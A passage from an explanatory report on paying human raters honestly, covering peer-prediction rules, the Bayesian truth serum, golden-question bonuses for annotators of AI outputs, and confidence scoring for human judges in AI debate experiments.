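If she noticed the claim, she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other rater will say yes. Answering yes then gives her a 76 percent chance of winning, and answering no gives her 72 percent. If she didn't notice it, answering no gives her an 84 percent chance and answering yes gives her 80 percent. Either way, the honest answer gives her the better chance of winning, even though she expects most raters to say no.

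This scheme works only if the other raters are honest. If everyone says no without reading anything, each rater wins 96 percent of the time, and anyone who says yes instead wins only 84 percent of the time. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because nobody gains by changing her answer alone and the employer learns nothing. Honest raters would win about 82 percent of the time on average, assuming that a quarter of them notice the claim (the share that makes the two predictions consistent).

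The employer also has to know the 40 and the 20 in advance, and everyone who gives the same answer must have the same expectations. Lehmann thinks these assumptions rarely hold in practice, though he finds them more plausible for data labeling than for complicated questions.

### A truth serum for ten raters

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, gets the expectations from the raters themselves. Each rater gives her own answer, predicts what percentage of people will give each answer, and receives a score with two parts.

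The information score rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. Let x be the share of raters who gave her answer, and let ȳ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer (for ten raters, the tenth root of the ten predictions multiplied together). Her information score is

log(x / ȳ)

The prediction score penalizes her for predicting badly. If xₖ is the actual share for answer k and yₖ is the share she predicted, it is

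Σ xₖ log(yₖ / xₖ)

This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose four of ten raters say the answer is misleading and predict that 40 percent will say so. The other six say it isn't and predict 20 percent. The geometric mean of the predictions is 26.4 percent for yes and 71.3 percent for no, which leads to these scores:

| | Four raters who say yes | Six raters who say no |
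|---|---|---|
| Information score | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Prediction score | 0 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.42 | −0.28 |

The minority wins because its answer was more common than the group expected. A rule that paid for agreement would have favored the majority.

A rater who saw nothing misleading has reason to say no honestly, even though that answer lost, because before the results come in she expects it to score higher than yes. She expects 80 percent of raters to say no, but she knows that people who disagree with her will predict a lower figure, which pulls the group's prediction down to about 76 percent. By her estimates, no should score about +0.06 and yes about −0.14. Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that the method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so that each expects her own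 answer to be surprisingly common. The proof also assumes a group so large that one person's answer barely changes the shares. With ten raters, a single answer moves them by 10 percentage points.

The truth serum has uninformative equilibria too. If all ten raters say no and predict that everyone will say no, they all get zero on both scores. Honest raters don't do better on average, because the totals in the table also add up to zero (apart from rounding). A group that agrees never to read anything would therefore earn as much as an honest one without doing the work.

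### Players who learned to exploit the rule

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find such equilibria by having nearly 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play a game. The players took the role of children on Halloween who each secretly received a candy from the same house. The house was equally likely to be a type that gave out M&M's 20 percent of the time or a type that gave them out 70 percent of the time, and both types gave out gummy bears otherwise. A clown then asked each child which candy she had received and paid her based on her claim and the other children's claims.

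An 11-page tutorial explained the game, and workers had to score at least 80 percent on a quiz to play. The tutorial told them they could claim either candy, and nobody told them that honesty would pay. They played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. Throughout the game, players could see the payments and a summary of earlier claims, but they could not talk.

Each player received her average payment per round as a bonus. Under the first payment rule, two players who both claimed M&M's got $1.50 each, and two who both claimed gummy bears got $1.20 each. If their claims differed, the one who said M&M's got 10 cents and the other got 30 cents. Honesty was an equilibrium that paid an average of 91 cents a round, but players earned more if they both always claimed M&M's. The researchers then tried three other rules.

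| Payment rule | Average payment if all were honest | Actual average | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.13 | 46% all M&M's | About 5% |
| Matching pays the same for both candies | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% all gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Someone always gains by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.87 | Under 5% | None |
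| Unanimous claims pay only 15 cents | $0.50 | $0.57 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first two rules, many players understood the incentives well enough to exploit them. When both candies paid the same, groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Players said in the exit survey that they had coordinated on gummy bears deliberately once they noticed this. Unlike the sellers of the $2 card, who lost money by misreading their rule, these players earned more than they would have by telling the truth.

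The last two rules took away most of the reward for giving identical answers, but only 20 percent of players under the third rule and 16 percent under the fourth were honest throughout. More than half of the players under the third rule made nearly random claims. Their payment depended on how many of three other players had claimed M&M's, and many probably couldn't work out which claim would earn them more.

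Another 411 people played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. This comparison may overstate the harm of peer prediction, because people on fixed pay also never saw anyone else's claims. Players only had to name the candy on their screen, so honesty took no effort, whereas an annotator on fixed pay can save time by not reading. Kong and colleagues add that a real employer would encourage raters to be truthful. An employer could also match raters with new partners for each task, which would make it harder for them to coordinate as these groups did.

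### Rules that use many tasks

Later rules try to pay raters more for honesty than for any coordinated answer. A 2016 rule by Shnayder and colleagues rewards two raters for agreeing on a task but subtracts the rate at which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose two annotators compare pairs of AI answers and each prefers the first answer half the time. They would agree on 50 percent of pairs by chance. If careful reading makes them agree on 80 percent, their average reward is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. If both always choose the first answer, they agree every time, but they would also agree every time by chance, so they earn nothing.

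Raters can still earn more than they would by reporting honestly if they all choose the longer answer. If the longer answer comes first in half of the pairs, they agree every time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so they earn 0.5 without reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that when raters share an easily observed cue such as length, a payment rule based only on their reports, with no advance knowledge of how honest reports are distributed, cannot guarantee that honesty earns the most. They recommend comparing some reports with a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat amount for the rest.

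Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often people coordinate in practice. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges the conflict but finds the evidence that coordination matters compelling. By contrast, *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a related bonus, the peer truth serum, corrected systematic biases among online workers and raised accuracy by up to 80 percent. Lehmann describes two later experiments with this bonus, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers. Participants learned its basic features, and the quality of their data improved slightly, but he doubts that they understood the rule itself.

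Raters may struggle to learn from even a rule that resists coordination. An annotator who reads carefully and sees her bonus fall has little reason to conclude that careful reading raises her pay. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) applied several rules to simulated and real student peer grades. The payments largely failed to reflect who had graded well, and the rules that reflected it best were easy to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how people grade made some of the rules better at reflecting grading quality and harder to manipulate.

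### Telling people that honesty pays

Prelec suggested that researchers needn't explain the truth serum and could just assure people that honesty would maximize their rewards. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". Most experiments on the serum have used it, so they test the effect of the assurance more than the effect of the formula.

Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize them was mistaken or lying. In the first experiment, 133 people also predicted how many others would claim to recognize each item. The researchers told the truth serum group that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would win $25. They asked the control group to be honest and paid $25 to a random third. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents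 for every item they claimed to recognize.

The second experiment, with 117 people online, paid $1.50 per point of the information score and showed people what they had earned after each item. The extra payment for claiming an item was 25 cents. The table gives the percentage of items that people claimed to recognize.

| | First experiment: real items | First experiment: invented items | Second experiment: real items | Second experiment: invented items |
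|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | 20 | 58 | 24 |
| Extra pay per claimed item | 71 | 42 | 77 | 55 |
| Truth serum | 57 | 14 | 54 | 13 |
| Truth serum and extra pay | 57 | 14 | 56 | 16 |

The truth serum almost erased the effect of paying people to exaggerate. But in the first experiment nobody saw a score until the end, so the formula could not have guided anyone's answers. People must have responded to the announcement and the prize attached to it. They also spent almost a minute longer on the survey than the control group, which suggests that some of the improvement came from answering more carefully.

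In a fourth experiment, 70 people earned money for every item they claimed. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52 percent of the invented items, compared with 21 percent in a truth serum group. Weaver and Prelec also asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to an arts agency. In the binding vote, 44 percent were in favor, compared with 76 percent in a hypothetical vote and 47 percent in a hypothetical vote where the researchers had announced a "Truth Score" that rewarded honesty. With 114 people in four groups, a sizable bias could have gone undetected. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee, which Lehmann reviews, 40 percent voted to donate when the vote was binding, 81 percent when it was hypothetical, and 66 percent when it was hypothetical with the announcement.

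*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared incentives for online workers on a task closer to annotation, answering questions about a website's content. The slides of the same title list 14 treatments, including moral appeals, a bonus for accuracy and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), Shaw and colleagues named the truth serum and the penalty for disagreement as the two clear winners. But Gao, Mao and colleagues note that the study used only a description of the truth serum. The successful treatments also asked workers to think about their peers' answers, which might improve accuracy by itself.

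The other experiments in this section are cited from Lehmann's review. Frank and colleagues (2017) had people flip coins and roll dice in private, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. People exaggerated less after hearing that an algorithm from MIT would measure how truthful they were. Showing them their scores added little. This experiment separates the announcement's effect from the formula's better than most, because the formula gives people no reason to be honest here. Someone learns nothing from her own coin flip about how often other people got heads, so it can't make her expect heads to be surprisingly common.

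Other results are weaker:

- Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that the truth serum did not change people's answers about their health, well-being and language skills, compared with a flat fee. When the survey had an answer already selected, people in the truth serum group were slightly less likely to leave it in place.
- Schoenegger found that the announcement changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) followed up with different questions and found no effect.

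Telling people that honest answers earn more seems to help most when they have a reason to exaggerate, since there may otherwise be little to correct.

### Learning from payments alone

In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec dropped the announcement. They told 27 people only that the money they earned for each answer would depend on that answer and on earlier participants' responses. They did not explain the formula or ask for honesty or predictions. After each of the 60 items, participants saw the payments, which were based on scores calculated in the second experiment.

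Overall, participants claimed to know 19 percent of the invented items, compared with 24 percent in the earlier control group and 13 percent in the earlier truth serum group. But their false claims declined as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they claimed to know fewer invented items than either earlier group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant. Their claims to know real items showed no clear change, so they had not simply started saying no to everything.

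This study is the best counterexample to Lehmann's claim that incentives don't work on people who don't understand them, and he cites it as evidence that the truth serum can work through feedback. Participants couldn't derive the formula, but the penalties were large enough for them to notice that they lost money when they claimed to know unfamiliar things. In the first experiment, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.99 on average in the truth serum group, while denying it scored +0.34. Under the binarized rule, by contrast, a rater could need thousands of tries to discover that a report 10 points off costs her money.

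The experiment is small, and its comparison groups came from an earlier study. Its fixed payments also made honesty easier to learn than it would be in a live system. The Halloween players could change which claims paid by changing their claims together, but these participants were paid from a set table that worked like an answer key. The results therefore don't show that annotators who score one another would learn to be honest.

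Researchers can also choose a rule that people can follow. Lehmann describes a study by Karger and colleagues (2021) in which 1,284 people made forecasts. The researchers told one group that it would earn the most by predicting what a team of proven forecasters had said. This group's forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no such incentive, and about as accurate as those of people scored against the actual outcomes. The instructions were easy to act on, because anyone who trusts the proven forecasters' judgment can try to work out the truth.

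In peer betting, a rule by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, a rater in effect bets on whether the share of people who give an answer will exceed a stated figure. According to Lehmann, they explained the rewards fully and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one, and could do extra unpaid work to see a marble drawn from it. They did more of this work under peer betting than for a flat fee, but less than when they bet on the right answer itself. More work led to better answers. In a second study, however, people under peer betting said they understood their task less well. In a separate experiment, a very similar rule had no effect on truthfulness.

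### Whether the announcement is true

Danz and colleagues could truthfully tell every participant that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, because the binarized rule doesn't depend on other participants' reports. Weaver and Prelec told participants that "people who tell the truth score higher overall". Under the truth serum, this is true only if the other raters are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs are roughly correct, and researchers can't guarantee that in advance. Lehmann considers such announcements potentially deceptive.

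He gives two examples. John and colleagues (2012) told psychologists that the truth serum rewarded honest answers about questionable research practices, but asked them how many people who had used these practices would deny it. The researchers evidently expected some people to lie, and in that case the formula no longer guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. In a survey of energy experts by Zhou and colleagues (2019), forecasts that oil prices would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by 51 percent or more, scored well, while forecasts in between scored badly, which makes no sense as a reward for accuracy.

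In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the announcement was broadly true, perhaps because people believed it. Claiming an invented item lowered the score in both groups that heard the announcement. The researchers also calculated scores for a group that earned 10 cents per claimed item and had never heard of the truth serum. There, claiming an invented item would have scored +0.23 and denying it +0.08, because false claims were more common than people had predicted. The formula can therefore start to reward exaggeration if enough raters exaggerate.

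Annotators have more chances to find this out than people who take one survey. Gao, Mao and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers constantly discuss tasks and employers in online forums, and an annotator who sees her scores over thousands of labels can compare them with what the employer promised. If she stops believing that honesty pays, the employer can no longer rely on the assurance that produced most of the effect in these experiments. If many of her colleagues stop believing it too, honesty may actually stop paying. Lehmann also warns that people who discover the exaggeration may distrust the employer's other instructions. The employer could instead say that honesty pays best as long as the others are honest, but that would not reassure a rater who doubts her colleagues.

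## Bonuses and hidden test questions for people who label AI outputs

An employer who knows the right answers to a few tasks can mix these tasks, called golden questions, in with the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right, instead of relying on annotators to score one another. There is little evidence that such bonuses make people more careful. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, an accuracy bonus produced no clear overall gain. Another experiment used golden questions but offered everyone the bonus, so it couldn't show whether the bonus changed anyone's work.

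### Pay and quality checks

Annotators usually earn a fixed amount per hour or per task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid $12 an hour through Prolific, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) paid $6.50 or $7.50 per task, or about $20 an hour. The English students who rated stories for *StoryAlign* (2026) had contracts and an agreed salary. Extra pay for good work seems rarer, but *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) paid its three expert annotators $30 an hour plus performance incentives.

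Employers mostly control quality by choosing whom to hire and whose work to keep. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) required applicants to get 9 of 10 trial tasks right, then had a second person label every task as a check. *StoryAlign* had someone review a random sample after every 50 groups of stories. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, hidden questions with preset answers made up 5 to 10 percent of each task for the crowd workers who evaluated summaries. *SimulatorArena* used an AI model to look for poor work after each batch, had its researchers review the rest, and barred about 6 percent of workers from further tasks. For workers on a fixed rate, the main consequence of failing such a check is losing the work.

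*Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2022 selected the most prolific annotators without filtering them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality.

Larger projects often leave hiring to outside companies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, to collect more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers from over 6,400 people. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

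What annotators learn about their evaluation varies. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI lists the pay for each project on its platform, and Translated lets annotators appeal bad ratings. Workers describe less openness. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists "unclear evaluation metrics" among the ways workers lack control over their work. Of the respondents, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented.

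凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a worker it calls Katya, who had to install monitoring software before she could start at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Other people reviewed her work, but nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Workers can also lose their jobs under rules that have nothing to do with accuracy. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that agencies audited contractors who trained OpenAI's models and fired some of them for using AI tools.

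### What a bonus requires annotators to know

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, and Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model the bonus as a contract:

1. The employer offers a base payment and a bonus for passing a quality test.
2. The annotator reads the offer and decides how much care to take. More care costs her more effort.
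3. The employer can't observe her effort, so it checks a sample of her work and pays the bonus if she passes.

Let η be the share of tasks she reads carefully, P(η) her chance of passing, V the value she places on the bonus and E(η) the cost of her effort. She chooses η to maximize

P(η) × V − E(η)

The base payment doesn't affect her choice, because she gets it either way.

The test is a noisy signal of effort because a careless annotator can pass by luck. Suppose the employer hides 20 golden questions among an annotator's tasks and pays the bonus for 18 correct answers. She always gets a question right if she reads it carefully, and otherwise flips a coin.

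| Share of tasks she reads carefully | Chance of answering each golden question correctly | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 70% | 4% |
| 60% | 80% | 21% |
| 80% | 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the labeler already reads 60 percent of the tasks, reading 80 percent raises her chance of the bonus by 47 percentage points. If she clicks at random on every task, starting to read a fifth of them raises it by less than half a point, so she has almost no reason to try a little harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove in general that extra care raises the chance of a bonus most when a labeler is near the pass mark.

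In both papers, the annotator chooses her effort after seeing the contract, so the bonus can motivate her only if she knows that it exists, roughly how much it is worth, what counts as a good answer, where the pass mark is, and that reading more carefully would raise her chance of reaching it. She doesn't need to understand the statistics behind the test.

A wrong belief about the pass mark can remove most of the incentive. If a labeler thinks 10 correct answers are enough, she will expect to pass 59 percent of the time by guessing and 98 percent of the time by reading only 40 percent of the tasks. Experience would correct her slowly, because after each batch she learns only whether she got the bonus.

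Testing more of a labeler's work helps the employer less when the bonus is pass-or-fail than when pay rises in proportion to the test score. On a long test, a labeler whose work is well above the pass mark is almost sure to pass, so she can put in less effort and move closer to the mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the employer's loss from not observing effort therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of tasks checked. With proportional pay, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Checking four times as many tasks would cut the loss by a little over half with a pass-or-fail bonus, and by about three-quarters with proportional pay.

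Proportional pay might also be easier to understand, because each correct test answer earns the same amount. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that proportional pay gives the employer less direct control over how careful annotators are. All these results assume that annotators correctly work out how their effort affects their pay.

### Choosing what to check

Many employers compare an annotator's labels with an expert's, but this works poorly when people have good reasons to disagree. Suppose an annotator and an expert each have a 60 percent chance of preferring answer A. An attentive annotator agrees with the expert 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and one who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. If both have a 95 percent chance of preferring A, the attentive annotator agrees 90.5 percent of the time, while the one who flips a coin still agrees 50 percent of the time.

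For three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an employer would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful from careless work. An employer who could pay experts to check that many labels could have them do the labeling instead.

One proposal is to show an annotator some of the same pairs twice and check whether she makes the same choice. This avoids penalizing her for an unusual preference. But the proposal's model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always chose the longer response could pass this check without reading, and could also beat some rules that compare raters.

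Liu, Cai and colleagues prefer golden questions that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. They propose picking pairs on which an existing reward model is very confident and having experts check them. In most of the six datasets they tried, human labels matched the model's prediction for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident. It is fine for annotators to know that golden questions exist, but if they can recognize them, they can make an effort only on those. Questions with obvious answers also test attention better than they test skill at close comparisons.

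### Two kinds of test question

Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific to compare golden questions that annotators could recognize with ones they couldn't. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs of AI answers to potentially harmful requests. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. Everyone read that they would earn a bonus worth half their base payment only if they correctly answered an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

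Forty-five people saw two golden questions that were ordinary pairs with a very clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and gave the answer to select. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Golden questions | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong | Gap |
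|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Hidden questions were better than announced ones at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones, probably because passing a hidden question takes the same work as labeling the other pairs, while passing an announced one only requires noticing an instruction.

In at least one of the announced questions, the added instruction was to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who judged the answers well but missed the added instruction would have failed the check.

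The two gaps differ by only 4 points, about a third of a question per person. This difference has a standard error of at least 5 points by a rough calculation, so it could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that hidden questions may encourage careful behavior, but the experiment can't show this because everyone was offered the bonus. Careful people do better on both the hidden questions and the rest, so people who pass would be more accurate than people who fail even if the bonus had no effect. If the bonus motivated people, everyone offered it should be more accurate on average than a similar group without it.

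### An accuracy bonus with a comparison group

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did include people without a bonus. Raters from Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. All earned an hourly rate, and some could also earn a bonus equal to that rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 percent right. The results below are for 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence.

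Raters without AI help were right 67.3 percent of the time without the bonus and 68.9 percent with it, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.302). Raters who saw evidence the AI had found were right 73.3 percent of the time without the bonus and 72.4 percent with it. A third pair of groups also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, and their accuracy too was slightly but not significantly lower with the bonus. The groups with both AI help and a bonus worked a week later than the others, which makes those comparisons a little less reliable.

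The bonus could still have helped. Judging by the standard error, the result for raters without AI help is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8. On sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The overall averages imply that accuracy on the other sentences did not improve.

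If raters misunderstood the bonus, they may have worked toward the wrong goal. For example, Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as incorrect in their analysis. If the bonus was scored the same way, a rater who didn't know this could have lost it by admitting she was unsure.

Raters who wanted to be accurate but lacked the skill would produce the same result. Some evidence supports this explanation. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their accuracy on these sentences without AI help was 74.1 percent. Seeing the AI's evidence had also helped raters who weren't offered a bonus.

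Raters may also have been trying hard already, which would have left little room for a bonus to increase their effort. The tutorial explained why fact-checking matters and asked them to put quality before quantity, and they had to answer every question on a comprehension quiz correctly before they could start.

Raters with the bonus took longer over each sentence, so they had probably noticed the bonus, but they may not have been working more carefully. A rater who is right 67 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of getting at least 80 percent right over six ratings, but only an 11 percent chance over fourteen, about the number that raters completed in an hour. Someone who understood the rule well could have slowed down to rate fewer sentences.

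A flat average doesn't show which of these explanations is right. To tell them apart, an experimenter could ask raters what they have to do to win the bonus and include some easy sentences that anyone who pays attention can judge. If raters who know the rule improve only on the easy sentences, they probably lack the skill to do better on the hard ones. If they don't improve on the easy sentences either, they were probably already paying attention or didn't think the bonus was worth more effort.

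### How a misread score could affect a reward model

The following illustration is arithmetic, not an observed case. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. A developer asks annotators to report this chance, promises to pay for accurate reports, and trains a reward model on the numbers. In the reward model described earlier, a reported probability q corresponds to a gap between the two answers' scores of

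log(q / (1 − q))

This quantity is called the log-odds.

| Reported chance that people prefer A | Gap in scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% (correct) | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | Infinite |

If annotators misread the payment rule and report 70 instead of 90 because a moderate answer looks safer (the pull to center), the gap shrinks by more than 60 percent. If they think confident answers earn more and report 100, no finite gap fits. The developer would probably cap the scores or average several reports first. Averaging helps if only a few people misread the rule. For example, nine reports of 90 and one of 100 average 91, which gives a gap of 2.31. Averaging does not help if everyone makes the same mistake and reports 70.

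The developer may also mistake the cause. Annotators who judged every pair carefully but hedged their reports would produce the same average as annotators who flipped a coin on half the pairs and chose A 90 percent of the time on the rest (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70). Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a version of their model in which carelessness multiplies the gap by a number between 0 and 1, and a multiplier of about 0.39 would explain the reports of 70. A developer who saw only these numbers might offer a larger bonus for careful reading, which would not help people who already read carefully but misunderstand the rule.

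Developers often ask annotators only which answer is better. An annotator then can't report a number such as 70, so misunderstanding the incentive rule matters only if it changes which answer she picks. If the scale also measures how strongly she prefers an answer, a misunderstanding can distort that too.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators from Scale AI mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while those from Translated more often called it only "slightly better". They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, directly or indirectly, to give stronger judgments. The tasks also differed, since Translated handled the multilingual ones. Wang and colleagues note that easier prompts could have made the answers more alike.

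### Using scores to choose raters

An employer can also use golden questions to decide whose labels to keep. This can work even if annotators don't know the questions exist. In the Prolific experiment, keeping only labels from people who passed both hidden questions would have left a set that was 92.2 percent accurate, even if the bonus had motivated nobody. The employer could also give more weight to labels from annotators with better scores.

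Combining several people's judgments doesn't require them to understand the payment rule either. In an earlier round of the DeepMind study, individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time across all 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict was right 80.6 percent.

Selecting labelers does require an accurate score, and two golden questions are too few to provide one. Someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time, while someone who is right 92 percent of the time fails at least one about 15 percent of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

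The score must also measure the quality the employer wants. Wang and colleagues dropped the ratings that differed most from the others, which probably removed some careless answers but also some careful ones from people with unusual preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing annotators can reverse majority verdicts, so this kind of filtering can change what a model learns.

Once annotators know or suspect that a score decides who gets more work, the score also affects how they behave. *SimulatorArena* accepted only people whose previous employers had approved at least 98 percent of their work, so a few rejections could shut someone out of similar jobs. An annotator who worries about this has a reason to give the answer she thinks the employer expects, even if nobody has offered her a bonus. If she guesses wrong, the quality check can make her labels worse.

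## Scoring the human judges of AI debates

Golden questions work only if someone already knows a few of the answers, but developers also want human feedback on questions that no available annotator can check. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for rival answers while a less informed person judges between them. Researchers usually ask the judge how sure she is as well as who won, so they again need someone to report an honest probability. In one such experiment, many judges who saw a proper score during training thought they would do best by always claiming full confidence.

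### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Their debate protocol, the procedure that sets who speaks when and who decides, had four steps:

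1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and states how likely she thinks each one is.
2. Two debaters, one assigned the right answer and one the wrong answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions and updates her probabilities. The debaters reply in turn, and can quote short passages that the software marks as genuine.
4. The judge repeats the third step as often as she likes. When she ends the debate, her latest probabilities are her decision.

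Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When people played the experts, judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as the experts and found a similar gap, 88 percent to 78 percent.

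### Why a verdict is not enough

With only a verdict, the developer knows who won the debate but not how convincing the winner was. If the judge gives a probability, the developer can reward a debater more for a decisive argument than for a lucky one. Michael and colleagues also wanted judges to be able to say 55 percent after a confusing debate, because a developer can discount a mistake more easily when the judge was unsure.

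Confidence also helps in choosing which judgments to trust. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the judgments remained and 94 percent of those were right. When they combined several judges' answers to the same question, giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy in debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent.

Sorting and weighting judgments by confidence only requires that more confident judgments be right more often. If debaters are rewarded according to the judge's probability, the judge should also be calibrated, meaning that when she says 80 percent she is right about 80 percent of the time.

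### Bonuses for admitting doubt

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, attached money to each level of confidence. Their 16 main judges, freelancers hired online, had up to five minutes per judgment to look at a story and selected quotes, sometimes with written arguments for both answers. Each judge moved a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on each side expressed increasing confidence in one of the two answers. The researchers tried two sets of bonuses, shown here in cents per question.

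| Position | First bonuses: right | First bonuses: wrong | Second bonuses: right | Second bonuses: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely confident | +60 | −60 | +45 | −55 |
| Moderately confident | +45 | −30 | +40 | −33 |
| Slightly confident | +30 | −5 | +35 | −17 |
| Abstain | +15 | +15 | +20 | +20 |

Parrish and colleagues designed the first set of incentives so that a judge should abstain unless she was at least 60 percent sure, and choose complete confidence only if she was at least 70 percent sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, and the researchers then raised the thresholds to 75 and 85 percent.

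Judges who reported high confidence under the first set of payoffs were not necessarily making a mistake. A judge who is 80 percent sure earns an average of 36 cents by claiming complete confidence, 30 by claiming moderate confidence and 15 by abstaining. Judges who saw no arguments were right on about 81 percent of the questions they answered, so at their average accuracy, claiming complete confidence also earned the most.

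Under the second set, the same judge earns about 25 cents by choosing any of the three confident positions and 20 cents by abstaining. She has no reason to exaggerate, but also very little reason to choose carefully among the three.

The bonuses alone didn't explain why some judges avoided abstaining. In a survey after a pilot round, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. So when Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses, they also told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. Abstentions on the first judgment rose from 7 or 8 percent to between 23 and 26 percent. Because the new bonuses, the explanation and the promise were introduced together, the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

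The extra abstentions barely improved accuracy. Among judges without arguments, the share of answered questions they got right rose only from 81 to 82 percent, so they gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. The arguments didn't help judges under either set of bonuses.

### A proper score and a leaderboard

Michael and colleagues let judges state any probability and scored them with a logarithmic rule:

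S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue the debate. The best possible score is zero. A judge who ends the debate at once and says 50 percent scores −1.

By the time she makes her final report, the length penalty is the same whatever she says, so it can't tempt her to misreport. If she believes an answer has probability b and reports q, her expected loss from misreporting is

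b log₂(b / q) + (1 − b) log₂((1 − b) / (1 − q))

which is zero when q equals b and positive otherwise. The rule is therefore a proper scoring rule.

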